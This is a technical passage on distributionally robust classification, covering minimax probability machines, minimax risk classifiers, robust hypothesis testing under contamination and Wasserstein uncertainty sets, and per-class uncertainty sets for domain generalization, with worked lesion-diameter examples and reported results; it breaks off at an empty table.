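### When the means and covariances change

The guarantee requires the true means and covariances. Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, relax this to allow for estimation errors, and the same algebra applies if the means and covariances change at deployment. El Ghaoui (2002), in *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, sets out the model. Around the estimates $\bar x_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ for a class, it admits every mean and covariance with

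$$(\bar x-\bar x_0)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\bar x-\bar x_0)\le\nu^2,\qquad \|\Sigma-\Sigma_0\|_F\le\rho,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The variance of the score can then rise by at most $\rho\|a\|^2$, to $a^{\top}(\Sigma_0+\rho I)a$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the mean score can also move up to $\nu$ standard deviations towards the threshold. Each class must therefore start $\kappa+\nu$ of the enlarged standard deviations away:

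$$a\cdot(\bar x_0-\bar y_0)\ge(\kappa+\nu)\left(\sqrt{a^{\top}(\Sigma_{x0}+\rho I)a}+\sqrt{a^{\top}(\Sigma_{y0}+\rho I)a}\right).$$

If $\kappa_*$ is now the largest multiple that the enlarged spreads allow, the worst-case error is

$$\frac{1}{1+\max(0,\,\kappa_*-\nu)^2}.$$

For the lesions, with means 6 mm apart and standard deviations of 1 mm:

| Allowed change in each class | $\kappa_*-\nu$ | Guaranteed accuracy | Gap needed for 90% |
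|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 90% | 6 mm |
| Mean moves by 0.5 standard deviations | 2.5 | 86.2% | 7 mm |
| Standard deviation rises to 1.2 mm | 2.5 | 86.2% | 7.2 mm |
| Both | 2 | 80% | 8.4 mm |

The guaranteed accuracy falls quickly as shifts get larger. In El Ghaoui's two-dimensional example, $\kappa_*$ is 2.87, and a $\nu$ of 1.87 lowers the guarantee from 89.2% to 50%.

If both means may move by the same $\nu$, the best classifier stays the same, because the boundary that maximizes $\kappa$ also maximizes $\kappa-\nu$. Accounting for such a shift makes the guarantee more realistic but does not make the classifier more robust. Uncertainty about the covariances does change the boundary, because adding $\rho I$ to the covariances penalizes large weights, as an ordinary regularizer does. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) derives this penalty and a reweighting of the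 classes from different assumptions about how the covariances vary. *The Minimum Error Minimax Probability Machine* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2004) gives each class its own $\nu$, which moves the threshold away from the class whose mean is less certain.

The model measures a change in the mean in units of within-class spread. This suits sampling error, which is larger for more variable measurements, but it may not suit changes caused by a new camera. If every training photograph came from one camera with fixed lighting, brightness would hardly vary within a class, and even a slight change in brightness could require a very large $\nu$.

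### Guaranteed and measured accuracy

Lanckriet and colleagues compared the guarantee with test accuracy on five datasets, averaging over 50 random splits into 90% training and 10% test data. The last column below gives the accuracy that two Gaussian classes would have at the separation $\kappa$ corresponding to each guarantee.

| Dataset, linear classifier | Guaranteed | Measured | If both classes were Gaussian |
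|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 80.2% | 96.0% | 97.8% |
| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 85.4% | 90.5% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 75.1% | 90.1% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 73.8% | 75.0% |

Measured accuracy was always above the guarantee and below the Gaussian figure, and on every dataset except Sonar it was closer to the Gaussian figure. Twonorm is synthetic and its classes are Gaussian, so nearly all of the gap between its guarantee and its measured accuracy comes from not assuming Gaussian classes. On Pima diabetes the guaranteed accuracy is below 50%, although the classifier is right almost three quarters of the time. On most of the datasets, the method was about as accurate as a linear support vector machine, or more accurate.

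This is a weak test of the bound because the test examples came from the same source as the training examples, and there was no reason to expect either to resemble the worst case. The results show how loose the guarantee is on ordinary data, but they don't show whether it would hold if the distribution shifted.

The guarantees are loose partly because both classes must have the same worst-case accuracy. Huang and colleagues drop this requirement and maximize the average guarantee, weighted by class size. On Ionosphere, the average guarantee rose from 63.4% to 74.5% and measured accuracy from 84.8% to 88.5%. However, the two classes can then have very different guarantees. On Pima diabetes, the average guarantee rose from 32.0% to 41.3%, but the guarantee for one class was only 0.9%.

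Huang and colleagues show that skewness also affects the bound, which is tighter when a class's long tail points towards the boundary and looser when the tail points away. An uncertainty set that also fixed the third moments could account for skewness, but computing the tightest bound from third or higher moments is NP-hard in general.

A more serious problem is that the means and covariances are themselves estimates. *High-Probability Minimax Probability Machines* points out that the bound is valid only when they are known in advance. Huang and colleagues give an example with ten training points from each of two Gaussian classes. The Gaussian formula guaranteed 99.1% accuracy, but test accuracy was 93.0%. After they allowed for errors in the estimates, the guarantee fell to 87.3% and test accuracy rose to 98.0%. However, they set $\nu$ and $\rho$ from the true means and covariances, which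 a practitioner would not have. The distribution-free formula would have guaranteed only about 85%, which happened to be low enough to cover the estimation error in this example.

The gap between guaranteed and measured accuracy may be smaller in high dimensions, where a small sample can make classes look better separated than they are. Lanckriet and colleagues also trained nonlinear classifiers, using a Gaussian kernel to map the data implicitly into a space with many more dimensions. On the Sonar dataset, this raised the guarantee from 62.4% to 87.1% and measured accuracy from 75.1% to 89.8%. The gap shrank from 12.7 points to 2.7, probably because the separation was overestimated rather than because the bound is tight.

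*Deep Minimax Probability Machine* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2019) applies the condition to the last hidden layer of a neural network and trains the whole network to increase the separation there. On ten two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, accuracy was on average 0.31 points lower than an ordinary network's. Accuracy fell more slowly under fast gradient attacks, but these attacks may have been weaker because they followed the gradient of the new loss, which depends on class statistics and not on whether a particular image is classified correctly. The guarantee also concerns the means and covariances of the hidden features, and even if we know how the images shift, we do not directly know how those will change.

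### Minimax risk classifiers

A classifier that randomizes near the boundary can handle this uncertainty better than a sharp threshold. In the lesion example, the worst distribution for the threshold puts 10% of benign lesions exactly at 6 mm. Suppose the classifier instead calls a lesion melanoma with a probability that rises linearly from 0 at 4.33 mm to 1 at 7.67 mm. It then classifies half of the 6 mm lesions correctly. For a benign lesion of diameter $x$, its error probability is at most $\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac{x-6}{10/3}\right)^2$. The average of this bound depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the diameter, and here it is 5%, so the classifier's error on benign lesions is at most half the threshold's worst-case error.

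For two classes with equal spread, randomizing in this way reduces the worst-case error to $1/(2(1+\kappa^2))$. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy needs a gap of 4σ instead of 6σ, and guaranteeing 99% needs 14σ instead of 20σ. No rule can do better, because at a gap of 4σ, for example, each class may have 20% of its members at the midpoint, where no rule can tell the two classes apart.

Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020), in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*, introduced *minimax risk classifiers*, which optimize over all rules, including randomized ones, and handle any number of classes. The user chooses features $\Phi(x,y)$, which are numbers computed from an input and its label, such as the diameter and squared diameter of lesions in each class. The uncertainty set is

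$$\mathcal U=\{\,p:\;|\mathbb{E}_p[\Phi(x,y)]-\tau|\le\lambda\,\},$$

where $\tau$ holds the features' training averages and $\lambda$ a tolerance for each one.

Although the search covers every possible rule, the solution has a simple form. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, prove that it is enough to find the coefficients $\mu$ that minimize

$$1-\tau\cdot\mu+\varphi(\mu)+\lambda\cdot|\mu|.$$

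The classifier gives label $y$ a probability based on the positive part of $\Phi(x,y)\cdot\mu-\varphi(\mu)$, where $\varphi(\mu)$ is the smallest constant that keeps the sum of these parts at or below 1 for every input. The minimum of the training objective is the worst-case error rate, so training produces the guarantee along with the classifier. The last term of the objective shrinks the coefficients of features whose averages are poorly known, often to zero. Always choosing the most probable label, instead of drawing one at random, at most doubles the error.

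The tolerances shrink quickly with more data. For features between −1 and 1, Mazuelas and colleagues show that

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2FK/\delta)}{n}}$$

is enough for the set to contain the true distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $F$ is the number of features per class and $K$ the number of classes. With 100 features, two classes, a million examples and 95% confidence, $\lambda$ is about 0.004. In ten dimensions, a Wasserstein ball around a million uniformly drawn examples needed a radius of at least 0.21. The moment set achieves this by constraining much less, so its worst-case error approaches the lowest possible error only if the number of suitable features also grows.

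The user can increase $\lambda$ to allow for a shift in particular averages. If an average moves beyond its tolerance, the bound on the error rises by at most the excess times the size of that feature's coefficient. An excess of 0.02 on a feature with coefficient 3 therefore adds at most 6 percentage points.

*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) extends the approach to a family of losses between absolute error and cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, the worst-case label probabilities equal the classifier's own. Under absolute error, they are uniform over every label the classifier gives nonzero probability, which makes this loss very cautious.

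Computation long limited these classifiers to modest problems. Training is a linear programme with one constraint for each combination of a training example and a non-empty subset of the classes. Ten classes have 1,023 such subsets, and 100 classes have more than $10^{30}$. Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, avoid listing them all:

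1. Solve the problem with a small selection of constraints and features.
2. For each example, sort the classes by score and add them to a subset one at a time for as long as this tightens the constraint. This finds the most violated constraint without checking every subset.
3. Add the most violated constraints and the most useful missing features, up to 400 of each.
4. Repeat until no violation exceeds a set tolerance.

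On MNIST, training took about 2,500 seconds, compared with 180,000 seconds for the earlier subgradient method. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it took about 27 hours. Neither the earlier method nor a multi-class support vector machine produced a solution for CIFAR-100 within the available time and memory. The speedup was around tenfold on two-class datasets with many examples, and about twofold when there were also tens of thousands of features.

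These experiments fixed $\lambda$ at 0.01 standard deviations for each feature, for regularization rather than to achieve a chosen level of confidence. One dataset, of handwritten digits, has 5,620 examples, so the typical sampling error in a feature's average is about 0.013 standard deviations, which is larger than $\lambda$. The worst-case error that the algorithm computes for this dataset is therefore not a reliable upper bound, even without a shift.

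## When the uncertainty sets of two classes overlap

With moment sets, both classes may have members at the same point, which limits what any classifier can guarantee. The same reasoning gives a limit for other uncertainty sets. Let the deployment inputs of class 1 follow any distribution in a set $\mathcal P_1$, and those of class 2 any distribution in $\mathcal P_2$. Statisticians call the problem of deciding which of the two sets an observation's distribution belongs to *robust hypothesis testing*.

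### The lowest possible error

Start with a single distribution for each class, $P_1$ and $P_2$. If a classifier assigns input $x$ to class 1 with probability $\pi(x)$, its two error rates add up to

$$\sum_x \big[(1-\pi(x))\,P_1(x)+\pi(x)\,P_2(x)\big].$$

The term for each $x$ is lowest when the classifier picks the class that produces $x$ more often, and it then equals the smaller of the two probabilities. The lowest error sum is therefore

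$$\sum_x \min\{P_1(x),P_2(x)\}=1-\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. For example, the pigment pattern that appears in 60% of melanomas and 10% of benign lesions gives a total variation distance of 0.5. A classifier that uses only this pattern misses 40% of melanomas and misclassifies 10% of benign lesions, so its error sum is also 0.5. A coin flip has an error sum of 1. If the classes are equally common, the average error is half the sum.

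For whole sets, the problem becomes

$$\inf_{\pi}\;\sup_{P_1\in\mathcal P_1,\,P_2\in\mathcal P_2}\big[\text{error sum}\big]\;=\;1-\inf_{P_1\in\mathcal P_1,\,P_2\in\mathcal P_2}\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2).$$

The left side cannot be smaller than the right, because knowing the pair of distributions in advance can only help. Equality has to be proved separately for each kind of set, and Xie and colleagues prove it for Wasserstein balls. The two distributions in the pair with the smallest total variation distance are called the *least favourable distributions*. The best robust classifier is also a best classifier for that pair, although ties need care.

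If the two sets share a distribution, both classes may follow it at deployment. Any classifier's worst-case error rates on the two classes then add up to at least 1, so no classifier can guarantee better results than a coin flip. Collecting more inputs from the same class does not change this.

### Huber's contamination sets

Robust testing began with a 1965 paper by Peter Huber, according to the review *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021). Huber's set for a class with distribution $P$ contains every mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon H$, where $H$ can be any distribution.

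A distribution $R$ belongs to the sets of both classes exactly when $R(x)$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)P_1(x)$ and at least $(1-\varepsilon)P_2(x)$ for every $x$. Such an $R$ exists if these minimum amounts add up to no more than 1:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_x\max\{P_1(x),P_2(x)\}\le 1.$$

The sum of the maxima is $1+\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)$, so the sets overlap exactly when

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

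*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses the same threshold to bound how accurate any estimate from contaminated data can be. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the threshold reaches 1, so the uncertainty sets of any two classes overlap.

Similar arguments work for other uncertainty sets. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, consider *subtractive contamination*, which removes some of a class's inputs and raises the probability of those that remain by a factor of at most $1+\varepsilon$.

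| Allowed change in each class | Sets overlap if total variation is at most | For ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive contamination | ε/(1+ε) | 0.091 |
| Huber's contamination | ε/(1−ε) | 0.111 |
| Total variation ball of radius ε | 2ε | 0.2 |

The subtractive set is the CVaR set with $\alpha=1/(1+\varepsilon)$, so the subtractive sets of two classes overlap exactly when the class distributions share at least $\alpha$ of their probability mass.

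If Huber's sets do not overlap, the worst contamination of each class falls where the other class is more common. The lowest possible sum of the two classes' error rates is then $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mathrm{TV})+2\varepsilon$. For example, if the lesion diameters in two classes are Gaussian with means of 3 mm and 9 mm and standard deviations of 1 mm, the total variation distance between the classes is 0.9973, and 5% contamination raises the lowest average error from 0.13% to 5.1%.

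### The censored likelihood ratio

Huber also found the best classifier. It computes the likelihood ratio $P_2(x)/P_1(x)$ but replaces any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit of that range. In the least favourable pair, contamination adds just enough probability to whichever class is less likely at $x$ to keep the ratio within this range.

For a single lesion, with both kinds of error weighted equally, this *censoring* does not change the classification, because the limits lie on either side of 1 and the ratio favours the same class before and after. Contamination raises the worst-case error without changing the best classifier, much as reweighting did under 0-1 loss.

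Censoring matters when a decision combines several inputs. Suppose a folder holds three lesion records that all belong to one class, with diameters of 4, 5 and 13 mm. For the Gaussian classes, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a diameter of $x$ mm is $6(x-6)$, so the records contribute −12, −6 and +42. Their sum is +24, which favours melanoma. With 5% contamination, censoring limits each contribution to between about −2.9 and +2.9. The sum becomes about −2.9, which favours benign, because the one extreme record can no longer outweigh the other two.

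Huber's least favourable pair stays the same for every number of inputs and every weighting of the two errors. Fauß and colleagues explain that this requires the pair to be the closest both in total variation and under a whole class of f-divergences. In 1973, Huber and Volker Strassen characterized the sets that have such a pair. In *Robust Multi-Hypothesis Testing with Moment-Constrained Uncertainty Sets* (2022), Magesh, Sun and colleagues show that moment sets may not have one. Their counterexample has only three possible inputs and a single limit on the mean.

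The assumed amount of contamination can also matter a great deal for batches. In an example from Vallinayagam and colleagues, one symbol has probability $2\varepsilon$ in class 1 and never occurs in class 2, so seeing it once proves the batch belongs to class 1. Within total variation balls of radius $\varepsilon$, the symbol can become equally common in both classes and so useless as evidence. A reliable test then needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, but only about $1/\varepsilon$ if the radius is halved. They also construct cases in which a test designed for slightly too little contamination fails completely, with an error sum that approaches 1 as the batch grows.

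### When Wasserstein balls meet

None of these overlap conditions depends on how similar the inputs are. Two classes of training photographs normally have no image in common, so the total variation distance between their empirical distributions is 1 even if the classes look almost alike. Xie and colleagues point out that Huber's method breaks down in this case. The likelihood ratio takes one value on the first class's training examples and another on the second's, but gives no useful information about a new image.

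For Wasserstein balls around the centres $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, with radii $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the condition is

$$W(Q_1,Q_2)\le\theta_1+\theta_2.$$

If a distribution lies in both balls, the triangle inequality gives this bound. For the converse, take an optimal transport plan from $Q_1$ to $Q_2$ and stop each move after a fraction $\theta_1/(\theta_1+\theta_2)$ of the distance. The resulting distribution is within $\theta_1$ of $Q_1$ and $\theta_2$ of $Q_2$, provided that the points along the way are possible inputs.

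The two Gaussian classes of lesions are 6 mm apart, because adding 6 mm to every benign diameter gives the melanoma distribution. Balls of equal radius around the two distributions therefore meet once the radius reaches 3 mm.

### Disjoint sets are not enough

If the radius is slightly below 3 mm, the balls don't overlap, but every classifier may still have a worst-case error close to that of random guessing. The simplest case shows how much farther apart the classes need to be. Suppose every training input of class 1 is at a point $a$ and every training input of class 2 is at a point $b$, a distance $D$ from $a$. Each class has a ball of radius $\theta$, with $D\ge2\theta$.

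Let $m$ be the amount of probability that the two distributions have in common after the inputs move, which is also the lowest error sum. Any shared probability at a point $x$ came from $a$ in class 1 and from $b$ in class 2. At order 1, the two moves together cost $|x-a|+|x-b|$ per unit of probability, which is at least $D$. The combined budget is $2\theta$, so $mD\le2\theta$ and

$$m\le\frac{2\theta}{D}.$$

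At order 2, the cost is the squared distance and each class has a budget of $\theta^2$. The sum $|x-a|^2+|x-b|^2$ is smallest at the midpoint, where it equals $D^2/2$. This gives $mD^2/2\le2\theta^2$, or

$$m\le\left(\frac{2\theta}{D}\right)^2.$$

Moving this much of each class to the midpoint attains both bounds, so these bounds are the exact minimal error sums. At order infinity, no input can move farther than $\theta$, so the classes cannot overlap once $D$ exceeds $2\theta$, and the error falls to zero.

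| Average worst-case error | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | D = 4θ | D = 2.8θ | D just over 2θ |
| 5% | D = 20θ | D = 6.3θ | D just over 2θ |
| 1% | D = 100θ | D = 14.1θ | D just over 2θ |

At order 1, a 5% average error thus requires ten times the distance that keeps the balls apart, or 6 mm for an average shift of 0.3 mm in each class. An average budget lets a few inputs move very far, as in the example of the ten lesions near a decision boundary.

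The best order-1 classifier chooses class 2 with a probability that rises linearly from 0 at $a$ to 1 at $b$. Moving a class 1 input by a distance $d$ raises its error probability by at most $d/D$, so the error rate on class 1 is at most $\theta/D$. A sharp threshold at the midpoint has twice the worst-case error, because an input has to move only $D/2$ to be misclassified.

The order-2 result is close to the one for moment sets. At $D=4\theta$, the best average error is 12.5% for the order-2 ball, compared with 10% when each class has a fixed mean and a standard deviation of $\theta$. The error is higher for the order-2 ball because the mean can also move.

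### Finding the least favourable pair

With real training data, the search for a least favourable pair covers every pair of distributions in the two balls. *Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2018) reduces this search to a finite problem. Moving probability increases the error only if it ends up where the other class also has probability. At order 1, if probability from two training examples meets at a point between them, the total distance moved is no less than if it moved from one example to the other. Some least favourable pair therefore places all its probability on the observed examples.

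Let $c(l,m)$ be the distance between examples $l$ and $m$, and let $\gamma_k(l,m)$ be the amount of class $k$'s probability that moves from $l$ to $m$. The problem is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\gamma_1,\gamma_2\ge0}\quad&\sum_m\min\{p_1(m),p_2(m)\}, \qquad p_k(m)=\sum_l\gamma_k(l,m),\\
\text{subject to}\quad&\sum_m\gamma_k(l,m)=Q_k(l),\qquad \sum_{l,m}\gamma_k(l,m)\,c(l,m)\le\theta_k .
\end{aligned}$$

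The first constraint makes each class start from its training data, and the second keeps it within its budget. The problem is convex. Its size grows with the square of the number of examples but does not depend on the number of dimensions once the pairwise distances are known. The reduction fails at order 2, where moving two points to their midpoint uses less budget in total than moving one all the way to the other.

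Gao and colleagues minimized a convex substitute for the error rate. If some classifier misclassifies less than 5% of each class in the worst case, their method guarantees that the sum of the two classes' error rates is below 10% with the hinge loss and below 44% with an exponential loss. Xie and colleagues avoided this approximation by allowing randomized classifiers, for which the sum is linear in $\pi$.

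### An example with three training points

Xie and colleagues illustrate the method with one training example of class 1 at −2 and two of class 2, at 1 and 3. Both radii are 1. Solving the convex problem gives the following pair:

| Probability at | −2 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, training data | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 1, least favourable | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Class 2, training data | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
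| Class 2, least favourable | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Smaller of the two least favourable values | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The last row adds up to 0.60, so the best guaranteed average error is half that, 30%. The same total follows from the combined budget of 2. Making the classes coincide uses 3 units of budget per unit of probability for the example at 1, and 5 for the example at 3. Covering all 0.5 of the nearer example's probability uses 1.5, and the remaining 0.5 of the budget covers 0.1 of the farther one's. If both class 2 examples were at their mean, 2, the point-mass formula would give only 0.50.

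At the point 1, the two least favourable probabilities are equal, so either choice is optimal against this pair. The choice still matters, because a poor one could lead to more errors under other pairs in the balls. The robust classifier chooses class 1 there with probability 0.4, and its worst-case error rates are 20% for class 1 and 40% for class 2. If it always chose class 1 there, all of class 2's probability could move to that point within its budget, and the error sum would rise to 1.2.

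For a new input, the theory gives a range of acceptable probabilities for choosing class 1. At 0, the probability must be 0.6, while at −4 any value from 0.6 to 1 preserves the guarantee. Xie and colleagues pick a value by smoothing the least favourable distributions and adjusting the result to fit the range. Their method partly answers Xu and colleagues' objection that a test built from discrete worst cases is defined only at the training points.

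### Detecting changes in human activity

Gao and colleagues used overlap between uncertainty sets to detect when a person switched between activities such as jogging and walking, based on phone accelerometer readings. Their method compares the readings before and after a possible change. If nothing has changed, the two groups come from the same distribution, and their uncertainty sets should overlap. They therefore resampled readings from before a change and chose a radius for the sets at which the least favourable pair of distributions was almost always nearly identical.

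On 100 sequences, at the same rate of false alarms, the method detected changes sooner than Hotelling's control chart, a standard technique based on the mean and covariance. The version that minimized total variation distance outperformed one based on Hellinger distance, another f-divergence. The result supports using the full distribution when a change barely affects the mean and covariance. The experiment does not test robustness to a new phone or a new group of people, because the radius reflects only sampling variation within the recorded data.

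### Sinkhorn sets and more than two classes

*A Data-Driven Approach to Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (2022) replaces the Wasserstein balls with Sinkhorn sets, again for small samples. The least favourable distributions are then continuous, so they assign likelihoods to new inputs without separate smoothing. But the method minimizes a smoothed approximation of the error, and Magesh and colleagues note that it has no guarantee on the worst-case error. *Non-Convex Robust Hypothesis Testing using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (2024) keeps the problem non-convex and makes it finite by building the classifier from randomly generated features. It also relates the robust problem to ordinary testing with a regularization penalty.

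With $K$ equally common classes, the lowest average error for fixed distributions is

$$1-\frac1K\sum_x\max_k P_k(x).$$

With three classes, a classifier can still be useful when two of them overlap. If those two share a distribution and the third is fully separate, the best average error is 1/3, compared with 2/3 for random guessing.

Magesh and colleagues handle several classes using moment sets like those of minimax risk classifiers, with the same tolerance $\eta$ for every average. Two sets cannot overlap if at least one average differs between the classes by more than $2\eta$. For continuous inputs, they solve a finite approximation whose optimal value converges to the true worst-case error. They also bound the resulting classifier's error over every distribution in the sets.

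Batches are harder to classify when there are more than two classes. The version of class 1 that most resembles class 2 is usually not the one that most resembles class 3, and which version is the worse case can depend on the inputs seen so far. Fauß and colleagues describe tests for several classes that are optimal in the worst case, but these tests are more complex to design and must be able to keep collecting inputs until the evidence is strong enough.

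## A set for each class, built from several training domains

*Domain generalization* is the task of learning from several domains to classify data from a domain that was absent from training, such as using labelled photographs from several hospitals to build a classifier for another hospital. The differences among the training domains can determine both the centre and the radius of each class's uncertainty set.

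*Class-Conditioned Domain Generalization via Wasserstein Distributional Robust Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for two classes, and *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) extended it to any number of classes. Both methods use a separate uncertainty set for each class because a new domain may change some classes more than others. They are meant for cases where a class in the new domain may look more like a different class in the training domains than like the same class, so that copying the label of the most similar training example fails.

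### Centre and radius

Let $\hat Q_k^r$ be the empirical distribution of class $k$ in training domain $r$, with $R$ domains in all. The centre of the set for class $k$ is the *Wasserstein barycentre*, the distribution with the lowest average squared distance to the domains:

$$B_k=\arg\min_B\;\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^R W_2^2(B,\hat Q_k^r),\qquad \theta_k=\max_r\,W_2(B_k,\hat Q_k^r).$$

The radius $\theta_k$ is the distance from the barycentre to the farthest domain.

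Suppose melanoma diameters have the same-shaped distribution in three hospitals, with means of 7, 8 and 12 mm. The distance between two such distributions is the difference between their means. The barycentre has the same shape and a mean of 9 mm, and the radius is 3 mm. Pooling the three hospitals' data would also give a mean of 9 mm, but with a wider spread and perhaps a separate cluster near 12 mm. For this reason, *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning* (2026) uses the barycentre rather than a pooled centre to infer networks from several sources of data.

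The 2022 paper's formula omits the square, which changes the centre. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) points out, for a similar sum, that unsquared distances do not define the barycentre. They give a kind of median, which in this example has a mean of 8 mm and a radius of 4 mm.

With either centre, the set contains the class's distribution in every training domain, but it may not contain the class's distribution in a new domain. The bound on the risk of missing a new distribution, which holds for exchangeable hospitals, does not apply here because the training hospitals also determine the centre.

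### From the sets to a classifier

The methods represent each barycentre by a limited number of points and solve a convex programme to find the least favourable distributions. Each point then has one probability for every class, which the methods use as votes.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues developed this kind of voting for a single training domain in *Distributionally Robust Weighted k-Nearest Neighbors* (2020). In their example, the training set has a photograph of a mop, one of a dog, and one of a dog dressed as a mop. A new photograph of a mop looks most like the disguised dog, so a vote weighted by similarity gives the wrong label. Their method replaces each example's single vote with one weight per class, taken from the least favourable distributions. They prove that voting with only the nearest example's weights achieves the lowest possible worst-case risk when the distributions in the uncertainty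 sets are restricted to the training points.

The 2021 method classifies a new input using the three nearest barycentre points. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities at each point and combines these values, giving closer points more weight.

The 2022 programme measures squared distances but allows probability only on the barycentre points, so it can miss worst cases in which probability from two classes moves to the same point halfway between them. If each class has a single barycentre point and the two points are $4\theta$ apart, the programme gives an average worst-case error of 6.25%, half the true value. At $2\theta$, the full sets share a distribution and the true error is 50%, but the programme gives 25% and returns distributions that can still be distinguished.

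### Overlap on VLCS

VLCS combines four image collections (PASCAL VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09) that share five classes: bird, car, chair, dog and person. In 2022 Wang and colleagues compared the sum of the two radii with the distance between the barycentres for each pair of classes. The sum was larger for all ten pairs, so every pair of sets overlaps.

If the sets for two classes overlap, no classifier can guarantee better than chance at telling those classes apart. The limit for all five classes together is less severe, because the five sets need not have a distribution in common. For example, if bird and car share one distribution, chair and dog share another, and all five classes are equally common, the average error is at least 40%, compared with 80% for random guessing.

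Classifying the photographs may still be possible despite this result, because a ball ignores the direction in which the domains differ. Suppose photographs from three hospitals differ only in brightness, by −2, 0 and 2 units, and melanomas are 3 units larger in diameter than benign lesions in every hospital. Both radii are 2, so their sum of 4 exceeds the 3 units between the barycentres. The sets overlap because each ball allows diameter to change as much as brightness, even though diameter separates the classes perfectly in all three hospitals.

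Small samples also enlarge the radii, which is how Wang and colleagues explain the overlap. The effect can be very large with many features. For example, suppose three identical domains have a few images per class, described by 4,096 independent features with a standard deviation of 1. If the class means are 20 units apart, a threshold halfway between them makes almost no errors. But each image is about 52 units from its barycentre point because individual images vary, and the two barycentres are only about 56 units apart, so the sets overlap even though there is no shift. Real features are correlated, which weakens the effect, but the VLCS experiments used 4,096 features and at most 25 training images per class in each domain.

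### Shrinking the radii

The 2021 method reduces both radii in small, equal steps. After each step it solves for the least favourable distributions again, and it stops when they differ significantly in a chi-squared test (p < 0.05).

The first step already excludes a training domain from each set, because the initial radius equaled the distance to the farthest one. In the brightness example, the sets separate only when the radii fall below 1.5, which excludes two of the three hospitals.

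A significant difference can also be too small to be useful. Suppose 50% of one class and 65% of the other have a feature, and the test has 100 examples of each class. The p-value is about 0.03, but the best classifier based on this feature still has an average error of 42.5%. With more examples, a smaller difference would be significant.

### A minimum distance between the classes

The 2022 method keeps the radii and restricts which distributions can occur together. For every pair of classes $u$ and $v$, it requires

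$$W_2(P_u,P_v)\ge\delta,$$

and chooses $\delta$ with validation data. In the brightness example, $\delta=3$ would keep every hospital and exclude only combinations in which the classes move closer together than they were in any of them. This is a better remedy than shrinking the radii, but it assumes that the classes will stay at least $\delta$ apart at deployment. The combinations it excludes are among the hardest that the original sets contained.

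Distance alone also does not ensure a low error. If two classes share 95% of their distribution and the remaining 5% lies 10 mm apart, the Wasserstein distance is 2.2 mm, but the lowest possible average error is 47.5%.

A more basic problem is that the published convex programme does not enforce the requirement. For each pair of classes it introduces a transport plan $\beta$ from $P_u$ to $P_v$ and imposes

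$$\sum_{i,j}\beta(i,j)\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2\ge\delta^2.$$

The squared Wasserstein distance is the smallest mean squared displacement over all transport plans, so the requirement holds only if every plan has a mean squared displacement of at least $\delta^2$. But $\beta$ is a free variable in the programme, so one plan that reaches $\delta^2$ is enough to satisfy the constraint. Suppose both classes have half their lesions at 3 mm and half at 9 mm. The distributions are identical, so their distance is zero, but a plan that swaps the two halves has a mean squared displacement of 36 mm². This pair therefore satisfies the programme's constraint for any $\delta$ up to 6 mm.

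This is not rare. If two identical distributions have standard deviation $s$, pairing their points at random gives a mean squared distance of twice the variance, so they always satisfy the constraint when $\delta\le\sqrt2\,s$. The constraint mainly excludes pairs of distributions concentrated around nearly the same point.

Correcting the constraint would make the problem non-convex. If $P$ and $Q$ are $\delta$ apart, the pairs $(P,Q)$ and $(Q,P)$ both satisfy the requirement, but their average violates it, because both entries become the mixture $(P+Q)/2$ and the distance between them is zero. Wang and colleagues call their programme a convex approximation. Tuning $\delta$ may still have improved their classifiers, but the image results below are not evidence for a guaranteed minimum distance.

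### Results on batteries

Wang and colleagues tested the 2021 method on simulated Gaussian data and on data from laboratory battery tests. In the simulation, they placed one class in the new domain close to where the other class lay in the training domains. Their method was far more accurate than a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the pooled data.

The battery task was to decide from 17 measurements whether a battery should be retired. The researchers trained on four datasets and tested on a fifth, all recorded under different conditions. Each training domain supplied only 16 to 38 examples, and the results are averages over 20 random samples. The researchers made the task harder by narrowing the gap in capacity between the classes. At level 6, one class contained batteries at or above 90.5% of capacity and the other contained those at or below 89.5%.

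| Accuracy by difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
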